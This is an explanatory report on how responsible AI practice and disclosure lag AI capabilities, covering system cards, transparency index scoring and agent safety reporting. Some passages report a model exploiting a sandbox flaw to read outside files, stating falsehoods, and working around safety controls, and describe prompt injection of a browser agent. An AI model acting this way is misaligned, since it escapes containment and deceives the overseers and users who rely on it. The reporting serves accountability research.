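# Why responsible AI practice lags behind AI capabilities, and how the gap is measured

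## What responsible AI practice and transparency mean

Responsible AI practice is what an organisation does to keep its AI systems safe, fair, private, secure and accountable. It includes testing a model for bias before release and naming a person with the authority to switch a system off, but not merely promising to do these things. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that the infrastructure for this work is growing, but unevenly and more slowly than organisations' use of AI.

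Much of the AI in question rests on foundation models, which are large AI models that companies train on broad data and that many products then use as their base. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which stressed that people can adapt one such model to a wide range of tasks. The same model may underlie a chatbot, a coding assistant and a hospital's note-taking software, so a flaw in it can appear in all of them. These models have improved fast. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies disclose, noted that GPT-3, a leading example in 2021, did a "passable job" on many tasks, and that by 2025 models had reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

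A developer is a company that trains and releases a foundation model, such as OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. A deployer is an organisation that uses AI built by others in its own work or products, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. Some companies are both. Neither can ensure responsible practice alone, because the developer knows what went into the model and the deployer knows whom it affects. For example, a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants cannot examine training data it has never seen, and the developer cannot watch how loan officers use the scores. It is still unsettled who should be held responsible when something goes wrong, and Stanford HAI counts this among the open problems of AI governance.

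### What responsible AI covers

Stanford HAI sort the subject into fourteen dimensions and arrange those in three layers.

The first layer covers what AI systems should achieve and includes nine of the fourteen dimensions, among them fairness, privacy, factuality, explainability and environmental sustainability. For example, a bank works on this layer when it checks whether its credit-scoring model rejects or misjudges some demographic groups more often than others, and corrects the model before using it.

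The second layer is how organisations control risks, and it covers security, safety and robustness. Suppose a factory uses AI to spot anomalies in its machinery. Its engineers might deliberately attack the system, simulate broken sensors, monitor it in real time, and set it to hand control back to people when readings go out of range.

The third layer is accountability, which covers who is responsible, who oversees the system, and how a person harmed by it can get redress. An employer that screens job applicants with AI meets this standard if a human reviews every rejection, candidates learn that AI was involved and which factors counted, and they have a clear way to ask for reconsideration.

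The layers depend on one another. The bank's audit is of little use if nobody at the bank has the power to hold the model back. The fourteen dimensions also do not form a single scale of how responsible an organisation is. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy. It also reports that the standardised data needed to track progress over time does not exist for fairness, privacy and explainability. Any claim that practice as a whole is ahead or behind therefore combines dimensions that can conflict, some of which nobody measures consistently.

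### Transparency and its neighbours

Transparency is public disclosure of how a developer built, tested and released a model, and of how people use it, in enough detail for outsiders to act on. A developer that describes its training data as "publicly available text" has disclosed something, but not enough for a novelist to find out whether her books were included.

Researchers usually group disclosures by stage in a model's life. *Upstream* disclosure covers the inputs: data, computing power and human labour. *Model* disclosure covers the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks. *Downstream* disclosure covers what happens after release. To measure disclosure, Wan and colleagues break it into indicators, each of which is one question with a scoring rule, such as whether the developer has disclosed how much computing power it used in training.

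According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), businesses need disclosure to judge whether they can safely build on a model, academics to do research with one, policymakers to write sensible rules, and consumers to understand a model's limits or seek redress.

Transparency involves more than open weights, though people often treat the two as the same. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, even if its developer has not disclosed the data or methods behind it. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. *Can Open Be Too Open* (2026) goes further, requiring a fully transparent model to come with open weights, all or most of its training data, and an "open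 pipeline", meaning everything else that an outsider needs to understand how the developer built it.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is only partly open. Moonshot released the weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that the company withheld the training datasets and described only how it had collected them. A hospital with enough hardware can therefore run K3 on its own machines and alter it, but cannot search the training data for patients' records or check whether the data included the benchmark questions on which K3 did well.

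K3 is typical of open-weight models in this respect. In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Of the 27 open-weight releases, none disclosed enough for an outsider to replicate the data, and none gave access to the training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none met the data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

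Some developers release nearly everything. The six models of *K2-Horizon* (2026) came with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories, the logs of 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Even this sort of release can leave questions open for most readers, who could use a description of the data but not the data itself. In the audit by Islam and Zaman, all 14 reproducible models came with replicable data and training code, but none met the criterion for reporting which languages the data contained, and only three met the criterion for reporting its subject areas.

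A developer can also be fairly transparent while keeping its weights closed. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Writer, a company that sells closed-weight AI to businesses, scored 72 out of 100, while DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, scored 32. Open-weight developers scored higher on average, but you can't tell how much a developer has disclosed from whether its model is downloadable. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores the two separately, with up to 6 points for a model's availability and up to 12 for transparency about its data and methods.

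Explainability is the ability to give an understandable reason for a particular output, which is different from disclosing how a system was built. If a fraud-detection tool flags a payment and lists the main factors behind the alert, the merchant has an explanation, even if the developer has published nothing about how it built the tool. Conversely, a developer could publish all its code and training documents and still be unable to say why its model flagged that payment.

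Auditability is the ability of authorised people to inspect a system and verify that its makers built and ran it as they intended. Stanford HAI groups auditability and transparency into one dimension. This is reasonable for a city government that publishes a plain description of its model and also keeps the logs its auditors need. For AI companies, it helps to separate the two, because an auditor under a confidentiality agreement may see a great deal that the public never will. Third-party evaluation is testing of a model by people outside the company that made it. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whom a developer gives access similar to an employee's. Either can make a model more auditable without making it more transparent if the findings stay private.

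### Documents, activities and results

A company can score highly on transparency and still behave badly. Stanford HAI explains that the Foundation Model Transparency Index deliberately rates disclosure rather than corporate responsibility, so a company earns a point for disclosing that it does not pay its workers a living wage.

Evidence about responsible AI practice can concern a document, an activity or a result, and it helps to distinguish the three. The most important documents are the system card and the safety framework. In a system card (also called a model card), a developer describes a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An activity is something people did, such as running those tests. A result is a change in the world, most importantly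 less harm.

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has a model that answers customers' questions for insurance companies. Its published policy says staff will test each new version to see whether it serves people worse when they write in dialect. In March the release is running late, so the team skips the test but leaves the policy on the website. In June an engineer notices that the model sometimes gives one customer's address to another, spends two weeks tracing the fault and fixes it. Customers are safer, but nobody writes up the work and no outsider hears of it. In September Larkfield runs the dialect test, gets a good score and publishes it in the system card. But the test sentences came from American students, while most of the insurers' customers live in Glasgow, and they still get wrong answers about their claims. By December the largest insurer has stopped using the chatbot, so complaints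 drop.

Larkfield's staff made people safer only in June, but an outsider who judged Larkfield by its paperwork would give it credit for March and September instead. Larkfield did nothing in December, yet that month would most impress someone who judged it by complaints.

Missing documents are good evidence that outsiders cannot check a developer's responsible AI work, but weak evidence that the developer did not do it. Stanford HAI found that leading developers seldom publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, which are shared tests of safety, fairness, factuality or security rather than ability. It adds that these companies do run internal evaluations and have people attack their models to find failures, but rarely report this work in a form that outsiders can compare. Similarly, in the audit by Islam and Zaman, a zero means that the documents did not disclose enough, and the developer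 may still have done the work.

Disclosure can also fail to achieve its intended result. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a law can force a developer to reveal that it trained on copyrighted books, but the writers will have no remedy if the courts decide that such training is fair use.

Three measurements used to study the lag are the policy-practice gap, documentation delay and the coverage rate. The policy-practice gap is the difference between a rule an organisation has adopted and what it does, as at Larkfield in March. Documentation delay is the time between a model's release and the publication of its system card. If Larkfield's September card came out five weeks after the version it describes, the delay was five weeks. The coverage rate is the share of possible model-and-test combinations that have a published result. Five models and eight benchmarks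 make 40 combinations, so published results for ten of them give a coverage rate of 25%. Tests that developers run but don't publish don't count towards the rate.

### Where the documents came from

The first wave of responsible AI documents was made up of ethics principles, many of which companies and governments issued in the late 2010s. Examples include the OECD's AI principles and the European Union's ethics guidelines, both from 2019. These documents described what AI should be like in general, so a buyer could not use them to learn how a particular model performed.

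At about the same time, researchers proposed more specific paperwork. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) called for each dataset to come with a sheet explaining why it was made, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is good for. The idea came from the electronics industry, where every component has a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018, presented at a conference in January 2019) did the same for trained models. A model card was one or two pages long, covered matters such as intended use, test data and ethical considerations, and broke down performance figures by group. The proposal responded to commercial face-recognition systems, whose far higher error rates on darker-skinned women came to light only after the systems were in use.

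In "Model Cards for Model Reporting", Mitchell and colleagues warned in their outline of the training data section that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and added that companies need not reveal proprietary training techniques. Training data remains one of the subjects on which developers disclose least, and a developer that leaves it out of a model card today can claim, with some justification, to be following the original template.

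In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to manage their models' risks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Legislators have since begun to require some disclosure through the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Another California law, AB 2013, covers only training data and requires developers to state, among other things, whether their datasets include copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed the data.

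## What developers publish when they release a model

Most leading AI models now come with a system card. The original template was one or two pages long, but the longest cards now run to hundreds of pages. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 system and model cards totalling about 476,000 words. They turned the evidence into trading cards on a website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which covers 28 models from nine developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made 16 of the 28. Anthropic's system cards are the longest on average, so one of them gives a good idea of how much a developer can disclose and what it may still leave out.

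### Inside a long system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and has more than 200 pages. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is offered only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on 9 November. The successor's card has much the same sections, judging by the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

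| Part of the September card | Pages (approx.) | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, who ran the tests |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, risk from misaligned behaviour |
| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, safeguards against misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
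| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents, attacks through hidden instructions |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, ignoring constraints, evading oversight |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, mathematics, science, professional work |

The card opens with Anthropic's conclusions about risk. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

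Some of the findings are unflattering. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. The model was also more likely than recent Claude models to state falsehoods when instructed to. In one test of political influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and the scores were near the maximum.

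Readers can check some of this. Anyone who pays for Fable 5.1 can run public benchmarks on it and compare the scores. Website owners can check their logs to see whether ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler for training data, follows their instructions, as Anthropic says it does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also tested Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that METR's findings agree with its own low estimate of the risk from automated AI research.

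Other results are much harder to check. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and some used Mythos 5.1 or a version without safeguards, which ordinary customers can't get. Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. That could still be almost 100 cases per million, and readers can't see the logs.

Repeating a published test may not be enough to verify it. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders cannot confirm that the system tested is the one they are using, or that the transcript is complete. Tang contrasts AI systems with operating systems, where reproducible builds let outsiders verify the software's components.

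The clearest omissions are in the introduction. Anthropic describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public internet content, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but names no dataset and gives no quantities. In a single paragraph on the crowd workers who compare the model's answers and try to provoke failures, it says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but not how much the workers earn, how many there are or where they live. The table of contents has no heading for computing power, energy or carbon emissions. There were similar omissions for Anthropic's June models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about their release, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

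### A thinner record

Other developers publish much less about safety. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had reported by July 2025. Anthropic had described more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4 across 16 pages of its system card, while DeepSeek had reported none for R1.

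DeepSeek therefore did not tell R1's users whether the model could help someone make a weapon, while Opus 4's users had a detailed account they could dispute. But DeepSeek published R1's weights, so outside researchers could run such tests themselves and know exactly which system they were testing. Open weights solve part of Tang's problem even when the accompanying documents give little detail, though they don't reveal what the developer knew before release.

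### Capability results and safety results

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* recorded whether the developers of seven prominent models had published results on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible AI benchmarks. The capability benchmarks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. The responsible AI benchmarks included BBQ, which measures bias; SimpleQA, which measures factual accuracy; and StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

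The ticks in the two tables add up as follows.

| Model | Capability results (of 9) | Responsible AI results (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Coverage rate** | **36 of 63 (57%)** | **5 of 63 (8%)** |

The difference would still be large without Grok 4.1, whose row is empty, at 67% versus 9%. Stanford HAI's statement that almost all frontier developers report capability results is slightly overstated, because three developers supply two thirds of the ticks, and Meta and Mistral each reported only three of the nine benchmarks.

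Developers may test for responsible AI more than the low reporting rate suggests, because they seldom report their internal tests in a comparable form. The Fable 5.1 card, for example, has more than 120 pages on safety, security and alignment, but its table of contents names only one of the nine responsible AI benchmarks, BBQ. A card like this could get fewer ticks in Stanford HAI's table than another card, yet contain far more safety evidence.

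I therefore think the 8% measures how comparable developers' published results are. A buyer who wants to know which of two models is less biased usually cannot find out from those results. This is partly because a fairness test for a hiring tool may be useless for a medical one. But Stanford HAI notes that tests of refusals and resistance to attack apply more uniformly, and developers report those inconsistently too.

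### Social impacts

Shared benchmarks cover only part of what a developer might report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models.

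The researchers scored the reporting on each subject from 0 to 3. A vague statement such as "we check for bias" received a 1, and a concrete result with little explanation of the method received a 2. A report received a 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations.

This comparison probably makes developers look worse than they are. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper that ignored bias would not have entered the bias sample. But a developer's general release report scored zero on every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully someone reported a test, so a badly designed test can still earn a 3.

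The decline in reporting over time is harder to explain away. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Many developers stopped reporting things they had already shown they could report. The decline was not steady, since the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. With so few models per quarter, a few careful reports can change the average considerably.

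Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. A university researcher with access to a model can test it for bias without the developer's help. But the researcher cannot work out how much the data labellers earned, and can only guess at the energy used in training unless the developer discloses the computing power and the location of the data centre. Only 8% of the developers' release reports mentioned data or moderation labour, and outside sources added almost no information about it.

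### AI agents

Reporting is also weak for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 30 prominent agents available by the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as its price and emergency stop, using public documents and correspondence with developers. They did no testing of their own.

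Eight of the 45 fields covered safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields across the 30 agents (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%). Enterprise agents, which businesses use to automate their work, lacked safety information most often (66% of entries), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

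Developers reported capability benchmarks for nine agents but disclosed internal safety test results for only five. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot's and Manus's agents each had information in one.

Many agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Staufer and colleagues argue that a system card for the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. Only four agents had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

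Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, can carry out a task on the web with little chance for the user to intervene. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious webpage as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that reads such a page might send someone the user's data, whereas a chatbot might only give a bad answer. Perplexity had published research on defences against these attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

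The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* described safety disclosure for agents as "dangerously lagging". The index supports the claim about disclosure but is weaker evidence of danger, since a company with a blank field may have run the test and kept it private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

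### Late and missing cards

A card is most useful when people are deciding whether to adopt a model, but in 2025 several were published too late for that decision or were never published. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a card, explaining that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. A short card followed in mid-April. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) dates the fuller report it examines to 27 June, about three months after the first release.

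OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card and published a brief one in August.

Neither Google's explanation nor OpenAI's is very satisfying. The public could already use the Gemini model that Google called experimental, so users faced whatever risks it had. OpenAI's reasoning is more defensible, since a developer doesn't need to repeat every test for a minor update, but it lets the developer decide which models are important enough to document.

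The largest developers seem to have published model documentation more promptly in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* promised a system card at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and Campsie and colleagues had the card in their collection by 10 September, a week after the release. xAI was slower to change. Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a vendor's list of model documents, lists "no formal card" for Grok 4.20 and refers readers to the cards for older models. The vendor's list could be incomplete, but it is consistent with the account by Campsie and colleagues, who describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

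A system card published at launch, with any later corrections visible, is more useful to a buyer than a perfect one that arrives three months later. Publishing on time does make errors more likely, because staff must write the card while they are preparing the launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Two days later, Anthropic corrected several figures labelled with the wrong model's name and the setting it had given for the model's best result on one test. The errors were small, and Anthropic listed them in a changelog.

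### What a reporting standard asks for

Researchers have proposed standards to make the contents of model cards more consistent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed the criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

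Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 44% on a virology test. Under STREAM, the developer would also cover the following:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test bears on, what score would be worrying, and an example question with an answer.
- **Test construction and grading:** how many questions there were, what form they took, and who or what marked them.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were on, and what the testers did to get the best performance out of it.
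- **Model performance:** the typical score, how much it varied, and how many times the testers ran the test.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same questions, or some other point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded about risk, and what result would have changed its mind.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body.

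Leaving out one version of a test can change what a result appears to mean. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI gave both o3 and an older model, o1, a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran its recommended version, a harder one in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's report did not show. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI was not concealing the difference.

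Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They counted a criterion as partly met if a report contained the minimum elements. Between them, the reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question from a test, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would have disproved the developer's conclusion.

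The analysts had helped write the standard they were applying, and some of the grading required judgment. To reduce this problem, they had two people grade most tests independently and sent the results to the companies for comment. They also chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so the results do not show that the tests themselves were poor.

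Similar checklists now exist for other kinds of tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a volunteer-run project, lets developers check before a release whether they have left out any information its framework calls for.

### Whether longer cards are more informative

The length of a model card is a poor guide to what it covers. In the study by Reuel and colleagues, Anthropic's release reports averaged 0.51 for social impact, compared with 0.77 for DeepSeek's, and Anthropic scored zero on both environmental costs and labour. Those scores are for models up to 2025, but the 2026 Fable 5.1 card has the same gaps. Its extra pages are mostly about dangerous capabilities and the model's behaviour, the subjects Anthropic worries about most. A longer card can still contain more evidence, and some of the most useful material in the Fable 5.1 card, such as the sandbox incident, would be easy to cut from a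 short one.

Longer model cards also do not make models easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that developers often run different tests, and that even when two cards report the same benchmark, the developers may have used different subsets of the questions or given the models different tools.

The June card for Fable 5 had 319 pages, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a detailed commentary on it, acknowledges skipping parts. The commentary on the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, concentrates on what had changed. This is sensible for an expert who has read the earlier cards, but a hospital administrator reading one for the first time can't take that shortcut.

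One remedy for a long card is to publish a summary as well. The full card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* opens with what the company considers the most important facts about the launch, the first being the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. A summary helps most readers, but it also lets the developer choose what they see first.

A card is more informative when readers can trace each claim to its evidence. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, observes that developers now use these documents as part of how they answer to the public for their models, even though much of the decisive evidence stays inside the companies. Some of the missing evidence would take little space to publish. In the Opus 4 card, for example, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed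 none of them, though a sample question with the dangerous details removed would have fitted in a paragraph.

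## An index that scores what developers disclose

System cards are hard to compare because each developer decides what goes into its own. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on the same 100 questions and gives a point for each adequate answer. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes it as a composite index, which measures something complex, such as transparency, to score and rank companies.

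The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, so it is not strong evidence that AI companies are becoming more secretive.

### From 100 questions to a score

The questions, called indicators, range from what goes into building a model to how it is used. Each has a definition, scoring notes and a sample answer. A company gets one point or none for each indicator.

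| Subject | Indicators | Example | Average points, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs (upstream) | 34 | How much computing power did the final training run use? | 9.2 (27%) |
| The model | 30 | Did the developer test for risks before release and publish the results? | 13.8 (46%) |
| Use (downstream) | 36 | How often does the developer enforce its rules on acceptable use? | 17.8 (49%) |

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report answering all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven agreed. The researchers then added six they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score, so the average covers only 13 companies.

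The seven participants had four weeks to write their reports, and up to two more if they asked. For the other six companies, the researchers compiled the reports from company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers checked everything it found and did all the scoring themselves.

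Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. High agreement means the rules are fairly clear, but it doesn't show that they are good rules.

The researchers then sent the draft scores to all 13 companies. On average, a company clarified, corrected or added to its answers on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. A company that replies can therefore score considerably higher than one that doesn't.

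### One question, two answers

The first indicator covers how the developer acquired its training data. The scoring notes list the methods: using public datasets, crawling the web, reusing data from the developer's own products, licensing data, paying people to create it, generating it with other models, and any other method.

According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM answered that it had used public datasets, web crawling, licensing and synthetic data, and the researchers gave it the point.

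Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI repeated a sentence from the system card for its o3 model. The sentence said OpenAI had trained on "diverse datasets", including information publicly available on the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The researchers gave this no point because the exact methods were unclear. For example, public information could come from an existing dataset or from OpenAI's own crawler, and the word "including" means there may be other sources that OpenAI did not mention.

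This was a reasonable decision, but it shows how much a yes-or-no score can leave out. OpenAI earned zero both for this answer, which gives readers some information, and for its answer to the next question, about public datasets, which was "Not disclosed".

The scoring can also be lenient. IBM received a point on the training compute indicator even though its figure was for Granite 3.0 8B and the model being assessed was Granite 3.3. IBM reported 5.66×10²³ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, which it calculated by multiplying 832,102 hours of processor time by 6.8×10¹⁷ operations per hour. OpenAI disclosed nothing and received no point.

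### What the companies scored

The table gives the scores of all 13 companies in the 2025 edition, with their earlier scores where they have any.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
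| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | – | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | – | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | – | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | – | Researchers |

Wan and colleagues divide the companies into three tiers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78. The seven companies from Anthropic to Alibaba average 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and answered six questions that no other company answered adequately. Meta had the top score in 2023 but now ranks ninth.

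Companies disclose least about training data. They earned an average of 15% of the available points on the five indicators about its properties, such as size and languages, and eight companies earned none. They averaged 26% on computing power and its environmental impact. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute or energy the final training run used. In December 2026, Ritchie was still urging companies to publish the compute behind each model (*AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, 2026).

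Companies also disclose little about what happens after release. They scored 25% on usage data and 29% on impact, a category that includes who uses the model and which products rely on it. No company gave detailed usage statistics for its flagship model.

Companies disclose most about subjects that customers or lawyers would ask about anyway. They averaged 75% on the defences they offer to businesses that build on their models, and 69% on both release practices and acceptable use. All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes.

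Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published risk evaluations done before release. None disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

The researchers had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. The paper by Wan and colleagues appeared in a journal in 2026, so a 2026 citation of it refers to the same scores. The scores are for companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced.

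### Whether transparency really fell

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the 2025 results as a fall from the year before, and the average did drop by 17 points. But the set of companies, the authorship of the reports and the questions all changed between the two editions, and any of these changes could lower the average even if no company had become more secretive.

The change in companies had the largest measurable effect, accounting for 11 points of the drop in the average score. Five developers from the 2024 edition, which had averaged about 63, were absent in 2025. One was the joint project of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which had the top score of 85. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The rest of the drop came from the nine companies in both editions, whose average fell 6.1 points, from 55.3 to 49.2.

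Who wrote the reports also matters. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but the researchers had to write the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Without these two companies, the average fell only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1.

Among those seven companies, large gains at IBM and Writer offset falls at the other five. The median change was a loss of six points, the same as among all nine. A typical returning company therefore scored lower, though by much less than the headline figure suggests.

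The new questions are the hardest to correct for. Only nine of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024. Another 55 are new, and the researchers made the remaining 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many are stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing several of its model's abilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the specific abilities it had trained for in the later stages of development. To show that outsiders could reproduce a test, it now had to publish the code and prompts.

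Some rules became more lenient. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind. They can also earn a point for explaining that another company, such as a cloud provider, has the information and they don't.

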